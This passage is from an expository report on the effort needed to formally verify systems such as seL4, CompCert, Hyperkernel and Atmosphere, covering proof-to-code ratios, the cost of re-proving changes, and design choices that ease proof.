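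Pistachio, a microkernel from the same family, is a better comparison. A team in Karlsruhe wrote it after gaining experience on an earlier microkernel, and did not claim to have proved anything about it. Heiser puts the effort at a half to a third of seL4's, which fits seL4's total without tools. He adds that Pistachio's developers experimented less with the design and that its figure leaves out later bug-hunting. Both points make the real difference smaller. But Pistachio's six person-years are nearly three times what seL4's designers needed for their own code. Klein and colleagues credit the Haskell prototype for this saving and recommend the method even to teams that don't plan a proof. If they are right, Pistachio's team could have worked faster without any proof, and comparing the two kernels understates what the proof added.

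Proof looks cheap compared with certification. The $1,000 is a rule of thumb for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. At that level, evaluators rely on testing and inspection to check that the code matches the formal model. Klein concedes the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scheme mostly concerns security rather than functional correctness, and verification is only part of what an applicant pays for. Heiser traces a similar figure to the company Green Hills, whose estimate for its own microkernel covered everything from design to certification.

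A proof doesn't remove the need for the rest of that process. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that its compiler had qualified for use with the software of a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and that software developers could for the first time claim certification credit for using a compiler. The project called the qualification "a huge effort", which the company AbsInt carried out with guidance from Airbus. The qualification came well over a decade after the proof, and the published figures for the effort spent on CompCert don't include it.

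The most useful range for planning a new system is probably two to four times the cost of careful unverified work. The lower end depends on a forecast by the people who built the tools that a repeat would take 8 person-years. Klein's version, 8 to 10 person-years, assumes the same team and a similar program.

### CompCert's effort over time

CompCert took much less work. In 2009 the whole development came to 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years.

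| Part of CompCert in 2009 | Share | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler itself | 14% | about 5,900 |
| Definitions of the languages | 10% | about 4,200 |
| Correctness proof | 76% | about 31,900 |

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reported 50,000 lines and 4 person-years for CompCert. A later, less well-documented count is about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. Both counts average between 12,000 and 17,000 lines per person-year, so the work doesn't seem to have slowed down as the proof grew.

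The compiler also grew. It translates a program in a series of passes, each turning one language into a slightly lower-level one. The 2009 version had 14 passes and produced code for one family of processors. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023) lists 18 passes and four processor families. The proof of each pass concerns only the languages that pass translates between, so adding a pass requires little change to the other proofs.

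We can calculate how much proof multiplied the effort for seL4 but not for CompCert, because Leroy's team wrote the compiler and its proof together in Coq and reported a single total. The compiler and proof together have seven times as many lines as the compiler alone, but this doesn't tell us the ratio of effort, since there is no evidence that a line of proof takes as long to write as a line of the compiler.

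There is some evidence that the extra work made CompCert more reliable. Leroy quotes a group that spent three years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they had tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs. In early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they had found no wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

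### What a change costs

Software keeps changing after it is written, and a proof about the old version does not cover the new one. In 1979, when no one had yet proved a working operating system correct, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made this a central objection to program verification. They granted that a determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it would then stay the same, but real programs change. A small change can have disproportionately large effects, and they saw no reason to think that verifying a modified version would be any easier than verifying the original. They concluded that the "discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification", a line that Donaldson (2026) quotes in an essay on formal methods.

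The paper drew several replies, including *Letter to the Editor*, whose writer later wrote that the paper had made some excellent observations but had framed the debate as a choice between ignoring verification and believing in it as its most naive supporters did. Neither side had much evidence. The most serious attempt of the 1970s, a secure version of Unix at UCLA, had finished 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs after 5 person-years.

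seL4 provides evidence because its team kept changing the kernel and recorded what some of the changes cost.

| Change to seL4 | Time to build | Time to prove again |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| A new request that combines existing ones | 1 day | less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
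| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |
| A redesigned scheduler | not reported | 9 person-months |

The work of re-proving small changes was roughly proportional to their size. In one case the proof made a change easier, because the team could see from the invariants that an optimisation of about 20 lines needed only one line. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces was a far larger change. It altered 12% of the prototype and added another 37%, and the new proof work took about 32% as much effort as the team had already put into verification.

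Adding reply capabilities to seL4 changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year of proof work, equal to 17% of the original proof effort. A program running on seL4 can act on an object only if it holds a *capability*, a token that grants it specific rights. To make it faster for one program to call another and wait for the answer, the designers had the kernel create a special capability that lets the receiver reply once and then disappears. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, but now it did so while passing messages. The team had to prove that the conditions also held along many new paths through the code. Where they did not, the team had to prove special cases or change the invariants, then prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

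Relative to the amount of code involved, reply capabilities took about five times as much effort as the interrupts and address spaces. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore right that verification is discontinuous, in that the size of a change is a poor guide to the effort of proving it. Donaldson cites reply capabilities as an example of this problem. But the three were wrong, at least for seL4, that a changed program might be as hard to verify as a new one, because even the two most disruptive changes on record left most of the earlier proof work usable.

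Both changes came before the team finished the first full proof in July 2009, so they are evidence about development rather than upkeep. The scheduler redesign came later. It involved small edits in many places and required a new invariant for the whole kernel, that every thread queued to run is able to run. The deterministic specification for the confidentiality proof also came later and took 18.5 person-months, more than any other revision of the finished proof that the team recorded. Klein and colleagues say that they can't quantify the effort of upkeep in general, and they give no yearly figure. They do say that a proved kernel no longer needs the most common kind of maintenance, fixing mistakes in the code.

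The seL4 team could keep the proof current partly because they controlled what went into the kernel. Developers tried changes in a separate version and moved them into the main one only after talking to the people who would have to redo the proofs. After every change to the main version, a program rechecked all the proofs and listed those that no longer worked. Some improvements had to wait. In 2014, a faster way to find the next thread to run and a change to how the kernel withdraws capabilities were still unproved.

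The proof's survival only partly answers the 1979 objection. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind large commercial systems full of patches and special cases, whose requirements change all the time. seL4 is small, its purpose is stable, and its developers can refuse or postpone a change. Klein thought it infeasible, with the methods of the time, to prove the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines of code. A proof-gated agent may be in a worse position than the kernel's developers, because it can't postpone changes in its environment. When its model of the world has to change, any proof that relied on the old model may need redoing, and a small correction to the model could take as much proof work as reply capabilities did.

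## Why do some systems cost far more to prove than others?

People usually compare verified systems by their *proof-to-code ratio*, the lines of proof divided by the lines of verified code. seL4 has a much higher ratio than several later systems, which makes it look harder to prove. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser argues that the ratio means very little. His example is a table from a peer-reviewed paper that he declines to name. The paper printed only ratios, so he collected the sizes behind them, given here in thousands of lines.

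| System | Type of proof | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | automated | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Unnamed system X | automated | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Unnamed system Y | automated | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

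In an interactive proof, a person guides a proof assistant through the argument. In an automated proof, the programmer annotates the code and a solver looks for the steps of the proof. CertiKOS and SeKVM are hypervisors, programs that let several operating systems share one machine. Ironclad covers an entire software stack, including the kernel. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) reports that Ironclad's developers proved its functional correctness and the security of its information flow.

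Even the ratios themselves are unreliable. The unnamed paper gave 7.5 for system Y, but the updated sizes give 2.3.

### The same code with three specifications

The main problem with the ratio is that it does not reflect what the proof establishes. Heiser illustrates this with a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. A first specification might require the result to be as long as the input and in increasing order. A function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, would pass. It would fail if every number in the result also had to occur in the input, but a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] would still pass. The complete specification also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists.

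All three proofs cover the same code, but each added condition needs more proof, so the ratio of proof to code is highest for the most useful of the three.

*Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) shows some of this extra work for quicksort, which splits a list, sorts the parts and joins them again. The proof uses a lemma that the number of times x occurs in two joined lists is the sum of its counts in each. A proof that the output is in order, and nothing more, wouldn't require any counting.

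In *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment*, Faria and Abreu (2023) wrote ten small programs in Dafny, a language with an automated verifier, and counted the lines of code and specification. The counts give a rough test of which of the two matters more. Five of the ten programs are shown here.

| Program | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code |
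|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable marriage | 50 | 54 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hash set | 86 | 57 | 38 | 0.4 |
| Insertion sort | 13 | 10 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Eulerian circuit | 32 | 66 | 115 | 3.6 |
| Topological sorting | 19 | 21 | 94 | 4.9 |

The ratio varies about 25-fold, although the team and the tool were the same. Across all ten programs, lines of proof correlate more strongly with lines of specification (0.55) than with lines of code (0.09), which supports Heiser's view that the specification matters more.

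Specification length still leaves a lot unexplained. Topological sorting, which puts tasks in an order that respects their dependencies, has a much shorter specification than stable marriage but needed nine times as much proof. Its algorithm fits in six lines, but Faria and Abreu had to write seven lemmas to prove it correct. The difficulty was in the mathematics of graphs, which neither the length of the specification nor the length of the algorithm measures.

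### Proof size and the square of the statement

Heiser's second argument is that proofs don't grow in proportion to specifications. He relies on *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other Isabelle projects. One of these, JinjaThreads, formalizes a language similar to Java. The other proves the correctness of SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be made true.

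For each lemma, they counted the lines needed to state and prove both it and every lemma it depends on from the same project. They measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions needed to write it out, including those used inside other definitions.

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, illustrates a weakness of this measure. Suppose A depends on 100 definitions and B on 200, and C means "not A, or not B". The statement "C or not C" has a size of more than 300, but it is true whatever C means, so its proof doesn't need C's definition. The researchers therefore added an *idealised* size, which leaves out definitions that the proof doesn't use. For "C or not C", the idealised size is 2.

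In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. The table gives R², the share of the variation in proof size that the fitted curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last two columns describe each project's main theorem.

| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size | Definitions (idealised) | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 949 | 32,214 |
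| seL4, E refines A | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1,746 | 67,856 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1,083 | 8,116 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 453 | 39,821 |
| SAT solvers | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 57 | 21,788 |

The confidentiality project had the worst fit on the raw measure because a cluster of its lemmas included the kernel's whole abstract specification even though they were much more general results. Matichuk also tried straight lines and exponentials, which fitted badly, and a cubic, which fitted barely better than a quadratic.

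He explains the square by saying that proving n properties across k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof. A bigger system usually has more of both, and doubling both quadruples the length of the proof.

This pattern describes a project much better than it predicts the next one. The main theorem about SAT solvers involves 57 definitions and took 21,788 lines to prove. The theorem about seL4's integrity involves 1,083 definitions and took 8,116 lines, partly because the team could use invariants it had already proved, and the count excludes those earlier proofs. The coefficient of the squared term ranges from 0.006 to 4.1 across the six projects, a factor of almost 700.

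The fits may also be less certain than they look. A lemma's proof size includes the proofs of the lemmas it depends on, so many of the 15,018 data points count mostly the same lines and are far from independent.

Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, repeated the analysis on all 215 entries then in Isabelle's public archive. Only about 50 had an R² above 0.7, and the best fits were mostly software proofs. About half fell below 0.5 or had too few lemmas to fit a curve. In one formalized language, nearly every lemma had the same statement size, because each mentioned the same large definition. They concluded that statement size alone isn't enough to estimate proof size.

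The idealised measure also has a practical drawback, because nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished. Klein, Andronick and colleagues reply in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that an engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant definitions beforehand. A proof-gated agent would need to do something similar. The statement it has to prove about an action mentions its entire model of the environment, so the statement's raw size is always enormous, but the proof could be short if it needs only a small part of that model.

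All of these were interactive proofs, and Heiser acknowledges that automated proofs may follow a different rule. His table doesn't settle the matter even for interactive proofs. The figures below are each proof's size divided by the square of the specification's size and, separately, by the square of the code's size, all in thousands of lines.

| System | Proof ÷ specification² | Proof ÷ code² |
|---|---|---|
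| seL4 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| SeKVM | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| CertiKOS | 48 | 2.2 |

If specification size determined the amount of proof, the middle column would be roughly constant, but CertiKOS differs greatly from the other two systems. The last column varies much less, although Heiser calls the comparison with code meaningless. Concurrency might explain why CertiKOS differs, since its team also proved a version for multicore processors, and Klein et al. (2014) consider proofs about concurrent programs much harder than proofs about sequential ones. But with only three systems, either pattern could be an accident.

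Code and specification are also hard to separate because they tend to grow together. Klein and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of the abstract specification and the length of the C code across the requests that programs can make to seL4.

In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found that effort rose in proportion to lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4. If that holds generally, effort, like proof size, grows with the square of the specification's size. Klein and colleagues consider this inference only suggestive, because the studies behind it measured different things.

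If the chain holds, large systems will be very hard to prove. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and, with all its later proofs, more than 500,000 lines of proof. For a program of 100,000 lines, Matichuk expects tens of millions of lines of proof. Growth in proportion to code size would give about 5 million, while growth with its square would give about 50 million. If effort also grew with the square, the roughly 20 person-years spent on seL4's correctness proof would become about 2,000 for the larger program.

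### What splitting a system saves

Engineers usually deal with a large system by dividing it into modules, parts that work largely independently. If the cost of proof grows with the square of the specification's size S, Heiser shows that k equal and independent modules together cost

    k · (S/k)² = S²/k

Four modules would therefore cost a quarter as much as the undivided system. This is too optimistic, because each module needs a description of how it interacts with the others. Suppose that this makes each specification 20% longer. The cost is then

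    4 · (1.2 · S/4)² = 0.36 · S²

The saving falls from 75% to 64%, which is still large. It would disappear if each specification doubled in length with four modules, or grew by 41% with two. The team also has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should, which neither formula includes.

Whether the modules are independent matters more than the extra 20%. Matichuk attributes the work to checking properties against code. Dividing a system into four gives four groups of properties and four pieces of code, or 16 pairs that take equal work to check. If each group concerns only its own piece, the team checks 4 pairs, which is a quarter of the original work. If every property depends on all the code, the team checks all 16 and the work is unchanged. If 3 of the 12 pairs that cross module boundaries also matter, the team checks 7 pairs, which is 7/16, or 0.44, of the original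 work.

seL4 is close to the case where all 16 pairs matter. Klein et al. report that around 80% of the properties in the proof about its design concern the preservation of invariants, each of which has to hold across the whole kernel.

They also describe a hypothetical data structure that would be worse. It would record where each page of memory is, whether a program may use it, whether several programs share it until one of them writes to it, and where its contents are on disk. Each of these uses would need its own large invariant, and every operation would have to preserve all of them.

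Heiser doubts that modularity would make seL4 take much less effort to prove. He jokingly defines a microkernel as what is left "when you pull all the easy bits out of the kernel". In his experience, supposedly similar systems with simpler proofs have given up generality or performance. He is a co-author of seL4, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he doesn't name these systems.

Dividing a proof among people is easier than reducing the total work. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project who found that the interfaces between parts of a proof are rarely small or stable. They still structured each major step so that several people could work on it at once. This can shorten the schedule, but each person still has to prove that the shared invariants hold.

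### Automated proofs and weaker properties

Automated proofs need fewer lines written by people. In Heiser's table, the ratio of proof size to the square of specification size is 2.7 for Ironclad and 2.1 for system Y, against 6.9 for seL4 and 8.3 for SeKVM, a difference of about three times. Heiser gets a factor of five from curves he drew through the same points, though he doesn't claim that they predict anything. System X's ratio is 14, worse than seL4's, perhaps because the system is so small that fixed overhead dominates.

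Solvers don't remove the manual work, however. Chakraborty and colleagues cite reports of three to five lines of proof per line of code in systems whose developers used solvers. Heiser adds that solvers can handle only fairly simple specifications, so their low ratios of proof to code may partly reflect easier tasks.

Solvers can also make the effort of a proof harder to predict. Donaldson describes how renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a solver fail on a proof it previously found, even though neither change affects the meaning. Engineers working on a verified authorization system at Amazon reported that this problem grew with their code until it delayed releases. Faria and Abreu had a milder version of the problem with a lemma about paths through a graph, which took 20 seconds to verify. When they rewrote the argument to remove the first edge of the path instead of the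 last, the time fell below one second.

Another way to reduce the effort is to prove less. Donaldson's team did this with GPUVerify, a tool for programs that run thousands of threads at once on graphics processors. They aimed to prove only that a program has no data races, in which two threads use the same piece of memory in no fixed order and at least one of them changes it. This narrow goal let a relatively small team build a highly automatic tool, but the solver was still fragile.

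Safety properties aren't always easy to prove, though, because ruling out one kind of bad event can involve nearly all the code if nearly all of it could cause that event. Proving seL4's integrity theorem took little effort only because the team could build on its existing refinement proof. The team estimated that proving integrity directly about the C code would have taken about 6 person-years, more than half of what the two refinement proofs took.

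### The cost drivers

The evidence supports some of these explanations much better than others.

| What raises the cost of proof | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A more complete specification | Strong on the direction, since a proof of the full specification also proves its weaker parts; weak on the amount |
| A larger statement, with cost growing as the square | Moderate within software projects that used interactive proof; weak between projects |
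| Invariants that involve the whole system | Moderate, with detailed records but mostly from seL4 |
| Difficult mathematics behind the program | Clear from individual cases such as topological sorting, but nobody has a measure that works in advance |
| Interactive instead of automated proof | Weak on the size of the difference, because the systems also have different specifications |
| Concurrency | Weak in these comparisons, which rest on expert judgement and one unusual system |
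| More code | Contradictory: almost no relation in the ten Dafny programs, a close one in three interactive systems |

These explanations rest on very few data points. Heiser's table has six systems, which differ in language, purpose and what their teams proved. seL4 supplied 62% of the lemmas in the study by Matichuk and colleagues, and all nine projects in the study of effort were connected with seL4. Every project in these comparisons produced a proof, so they can't show how much effort teams spend on proofs they abandon. No team in them proved the same large system twice while changing only one of the drivers, which would be the most direct way to measure that driver's effect.

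## How is a system built so that it is easy to prove?

Most of the work of proving seL4 correct went into invariants, because every operation in the kernel has to preserve each of them. Designers can reduce that work by choosing a structure that needs fewer invariants, or one in which fewer pieces of code could break them. seL4, CompCert and several later kernels all use such structures, but their designers gave up different things for them.

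### seL4's design choices

Kernel programmers tend to start from the hardware and work upwards, while people who write proofs prefer simple models that leave out most of the hardware. Klein and colleagues used the Haskell prototype to bring the two groups together. The designers could test their design by running the prototype with real user programs on simulated hardware. A tool translated the prototype's code into Isabelle, where it became the executable specification, so nobody had to write one separately. This approach meant that the designers had to use only the part of Haskell that the tool could translate, and the team had to prove that every function finishes.

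The Haskell prototype couldn't serve as the finished kernel because Haskell programs need a run-time system, which is much bigger than seL4 and would be hard to verify. The run-time system also reclaims unused memory automatically, which makes it unsuitable for systems that must respond on time. An automatic translation into C would have simplified the proof but ruled out most fine-tuning for speed, so the programmers rewrote the prototype in C by hand. The first version took three weeks. The proof about the C code covers this rewriting, so nobody has to trust it, but that proof took about 3 person-years.

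seL4's programmers also gave up parts of C, including goto statements and calls through function pointers. They could never take the address of a local variable, so the proof could treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory. This was the most far-reaching restriction, because C programmers often use such addresses to return large results. seL4's programmers avoided returning results this way where they could, and used global variables where they couldn't.

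Global variables are hard to reason about because they usually need invariants that cover the whole kernel. Some of these invariants also fail briefly during normal operation. When the kernel adds an entry to a doubly linked list, the forward and backward pointers don't match until all of them are updated, so unrelated code mustn't run before then. Haskell helped because it makes a function's side effects explicit, so the designers noticed when they were adding shared state. They still kept some shared state for speed. The queues of threads that are ready to run duplicate information stored in the threads themselves, and the team had to prove that the two always match.

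seL4 leaves decisions about who gets how much memory to programs outside the kernel. The proof then only has to show that the mechanism is safe, for example that a new object lies entirely within free memory and overlaps nothing else. The designers wanted this arrangement mainly for precise control over memory use. Its drawback for verification is that the program making the decisions remains in the trusted base, and someone has to verify it separately.

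The choices about timing probably saved the most proof work. Suppose an operation consists of steps A, X and B, and the kernel may switch to another task at X. Step A must then leave the system in a state that is safe for anything that could run next, and anything that could run must leave it in a state that B can work with. seL4 avoids this by normally finishing each request before starting another. It also uses a single stack (the memory that tracks unfinished function calls) instead of one for each thread.

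Devices can still send interrupts at any time. seL4 mostly disables interrupts while the kernel runs, which delays the response but does little harm when operations are short. But destroying an object can take arbitrarily long, so the kernel checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points during that operation. If it finds one, it abandons the operation, handles the interrupt as a new event, and then restarts the operation, checking all its preconditions again. It records its progress in the last remaining capability to the object, which the team calls a zombie. Adding more of these points would make the kernel respond faster but require more proof.

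The team simplified the proof further by verifying seL4 for a single processor and running all device drivers except the timer's as ordinary programs. For these drivers, the kernel only turns a device's interrupt into a message, so the proof needs just a rough model of the interrupt hardware. Because programs and drivers can't call each other inside the kernel, the system depends heavily on fast messages.

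### Replacing a search of the whole system with a local check

seL4's memory management shows how invariants can save work while the kernel runs. A program with an *untyped* capability controls a region of free memory. It can ask the kernel to turn parts of that region into objects such as threads or page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones. The kernel creates a capability for each new object and records that it came from the untyped one. These records form the *capability derivation tree*.

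Suppose a program tries to put a page table in memory that used to hold a thread. If the kernel still has a reference to the old thread, it might later follow that reference and treat the page table as a thread. To prevent this, seL4 only checks whether the untyped capability has any children in the tree, rather than searching the whole system for such references.

In simplified form, three of the invariants that Klein and colleagues proved make this sufficient:

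1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object in a region descends from that region's untyped capability.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly.

If the untyped capability has no children, then by invariant 2 there are no capabilities to objects in its region. By invariant 1, those objects contain no references. If some object x elsewhere still referred to an object y in the region, then by invariant 3, y would contain a reference leading back to x, which contradicts the previous step. Therefore, no dangling references to the region exist anywhere in the system, and the kernel can establish this with a simple pointer comparison.

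The check is fast, but it relies on invariants about how seL4's own algorithms work, and proving invariants of this kind took most of the proof effort. Klein and colleagues argue that a conventional kernel, which allocates and frees memory wherever it needs to, would require similar records. Freeing memory, the difficult part, would occur at many places in its code, whereas in seL4 it occurs at only one.

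### CompCert's many small passes

CompCert is easier to divide than seL4 because it is a series of passes. The 2009 version had 14 passes, which went through eight intermediate languages. Each pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Coq to specify and prove, and each language took 300 to 600 lines to define.

Leroy joins two passes as follows:

    Compile(S) = Pass2(I)   if Pass1(S) = OK(I)
    Compile(S) = Error      if Pass1(S) = Error

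Suppose the source program S has a behaviour B that isn't a failure, and both passes succeed. The theorem about the first pass implies that the intermediate program I also has behaviour B. Since B isn't a failure, the theorem about the second pass applies to I, so the final program has behaviour B as well. The same argument works for any number of passes.

Leroy also chose an easier direction for each proof. In seL4's refinement proof, every step of the concrete system must have a match in the abstract one. For CompCert, he showed that every step of the original program has a match in the translated one, which is usually simpler because the proof can follow the original program step by step. This alone would still allow the translated program to do other things too. But CompCert's assembly language is deterministic, so a program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, and a translated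 program that has the right behaviour can't also have a wrong one. This shortcut depends on leaving out programs whose threads share memory.

The passes are small because combining them tends to complicate the proofs disproportionately, as Leroy (2009) reports in *A formally verified compiler back-end*. An early version chose registers (the processor's few fast storage slots), moved the remaining values to memory and arranged function calls in one pass. Splitting this pass in two made the proofs simpler overall. This fits the argument that splitting a system reduces the proof work when its parts are independent.

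The compiler has eight intermediate languages, several of them nearly identical, because their definitions specify what later passes may assume. For example, some registers can lose their contents during a function call. In the language that follows register allocation, these registers become undefined at every call, so a correct program can't rely on them and later passes may overwrite them. The method works less well when a later pass has to preserve a value. The definition of one language then has to account for what later passes will do, which Leroy admits makes the design less modular than he would like.

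The structure helped when the team adapted CompCert to ARM processors. About three quarters of the development didn't depend on the processor. The port took three weeks, and the team spent another three reorganising the proofs to make future ports easier.

The CompCert compiler itself runs more slowly because it was designed to be easier to prove. Each pass rebuilds its representation of the program, and the code uses data structures that it never modifies in place, because Coq can reason about these directly. Compilation takes up to about twice as long as with the standard compiler GCC at a basic optimisation level. CompCert also lacked many optimisations. Some of them need code in which each variable is assigned at only one place. Leroy hesitated to use this form partly because the property applies to a whole function, which makes it awkward to use in proofs about individual steps. For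 a few difficult tasks, including part of register allocation, CompCert runs an unproved program and checks its answers instead of proving the method used.

### Hyperkernel: changing what programs can ask for

seL4's designers still needed people to write long proofs. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, tried to make a kernel simple enough for an automatic solver. They started from xv6, a small Unix-like system for teaching, and redesigned the requests that programs can make to it.

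The verifier follows every branch and unrolls every loop in the code that handles a request. It turns the result into a logical formula and uses the solver Z3 to search for any case in which the code and the specification disagree. If there is no such case, the code is correct. If Z3 finds one, the programmer usually gets a concrete example of the bug. This method is practical only if every request finishes within a small, fixed number of steps.

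Many ordinary Unix requests don't. A Unix program refers to each open file by a number, and the request `dup(oldfd)` gives a file a second number, which must be the lowest one available. The kernel therefore has to check that all the lower numbers are in use, which takes longer as the table of files grows. Hyperkernel replaces this with

    dup(oldfd, newfd)

The program now chooses the new number, and the kernel only checks that it is free, so the number of steps no longer depends on the size of the table.

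The team applied the same idea throughout. A program that wants memory has to name a specific free page (a fixed-size block of memory). When a process ends, other programs free its pages one request at a time, and the kernel removes the process only once it has no pages, open files or child processes left. The kernel keeps a list of free pages only as a suggestion. It checks whichever page a program names, so the proof doesn't have to show that the list is complete.

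With this design, Z3 could check all 50 request and event handlers in about 15 minutes, and allowing 100 times as many pages did not noticeably change that time. Once the tools were ready, one of the researchers could verify a new request within an hour. The kernel has about 7,400 lines of code, including unverified start-up code, and the specifications and invariants together have fewer than 1,300.

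The solver still needed careful handling. To state that no two objects own the same resource, one would naturally write

    if own(x) = own(y), then x = y

for all objects x and y. Z3 coped badly with this, so the team introduced a function that goes from each resource back to its owner:

    owner(own(x)) = x

If two objects owned the same resource, this function would have to return both, which is impossible. The formula therefore rules out shared ownership without comparing pairs of objects.

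*BODHI* (2026), a paper on writing such specifications automatically, points out that this method needs no manual proof once the specification is correct. But the specification can contain the same mistake as the code. This happened with Hyperkernel's table of open files, and the team found the error only because they had also written a more general specification. That second specification required, among other things, that each file's recorded reference count be correct.

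Nelson and colleagues doubt that their method would work on an existing kernel. It wouldn't work on seL4's interface either, because revoking a capability can require an unbounded loop. Even for Hyperkernel, they needed three designs. They gave up the first, in Rust, partly because its ownership rules didn't suit a kernel with many entry points.

### Letting the programming language do part of the proof

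Rust has since become a popular language for verified systems, largely because of those same ownership rules. In C, two pointers may refer to the same memory, so writing through one can change what the program reads through the other. A proof has to rule this out wherever it would matter. Rust's compiler normally prevents a program from changing a value while another part is still using it. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, relies on these checks, so the questions it sends to Z3 are much simpler. The case studies in *Verus* contain about 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof.

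Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atmosphere*, used Verus to build a microkernel of about 6,000 lines of code. They kept C-style pointers, which Rust normally treats as unsafe, because kernels need them for fast lists and trees. To use such a pointer, the code must hold a matching *permission*. The code cannot copy a permission and must give it up when it frees the memory, so it cannot use that memory afterwards. Permissions exist only during verification, so they do not slow the program down.

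The main design choice was where to keep these permissions. Atmosphere arranges groups of processes in a tree, and each group has a path back to the root. If each group held its children's permissions, the natural definition of a correct path would be recursive, referring to the parent's path, then the grandparent's, and so on. Solvers are bad at recursive arguments. Chen and colleagues put all the permissions in one table at the top, so that the proof can refer to every group directly. They can then state the invariant without recursion. For any group c and any ancestor a on its path, the part of c's path before a equals a's own path.

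They compared the effect of this choice with NrOS, another kernel in Rust, whose page table also has a proof in Verus.

| Page table | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof ÷ code | Verification time on one thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NrOS, nested permissions | 400 | 5,329 | 13.3 | 112 seconds |
| Atmosphere, flat permissions | 496 | 2,168 | 4.4 | 33 seconds |

This comparison is unusually direct evidence that a system's structure affects how much work its proof takes, because the two page tables do similar jobs and both teams used the same tool. But it isn't a controlled experiment, since the code differs in other ways and Chen and colleagues were comparing their own design with someone else's.

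The verified parts of Atmosphere took about 1.5 person-years, far less than the 11 person-years for seL4's two refinement proofs. The flat design doesn't explain the whole difference, since Chen and colleagues had a modern tool and the experience of earlier teams. They also rewrote the kernel twice. Their overall ratio of 3.3 lines of proof per line of code isn't directly comparable to seL4's 19, because most of the lines counted as proof are specifications, including many internal ones, and only 5,800 are proofs and hints to the verifier.

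Atmosphere's trusted base is also larger than seL4's in some respects. It includes Verus, Z3, the Rust compiler and about 700 lines of assumptions not yet proved, while seL4's proof goes through Isabelle's small checker. A newer tool, RefinedRust, combines Rust with proofs that Rocq can check, even for unsafe pointer code. According to a SPLASH (2026) conference listing, it is still a prototype and doesn't yet support several common Rust features.

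### Three kinds of concession

The designers of these systems accepted slower code, fewer features or narrower conditions of use to make proof easier.

| System | Slower code | Fewer features | Narrower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | Repeats some work after an interrupt | Leaves memory policy and most drivers to other programs | One processor |
| CompCert (2009) | Slower compilation, fewer optimisations | Parts of C missing, such as goto | No threads that share memory |
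| Hyperkernel | Slower basic requests | No threads or shared pages | One processor |
| Atmosphere | Only one processor can run kernel code at a time | Can't withdraw a single resource from a group | Nothing comparable |

Designers can often choose what to give up to make a system easier to prove. The seL4 and Atmosphere teams both avoided proofs about several processors running kernel code at once. seL4's team verified the kernel for only one processor. Atmosphere runs on several processors but lets only one run kernel code at a time, which slows the system when many programs need the kernel at once.

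Slower code is the easiest to measure of the concessions made to simplify a proof. In the 1970s, the simplifications that the UCLA team needed for its proof made its kernel about ten times slower. Hyperkernel runs user programs as if they were on separate virtual machines, which simplifies reasoning about memory. But its simplest request takes about four times as many processor cycles as a similar one in Linux.

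Removing a feature from the kernel may only move the difficult work elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues examined eight recent bugs in xv6 and found that Hyperkernel's tools would have caught five. The other three were in the code that loads programs, which Hyperkernel leaves to software outside the kernel. That software could still contain the same mistakes, but they could no longer damage the kernel. Users who need programs to load correctly would still have to test or verify it.

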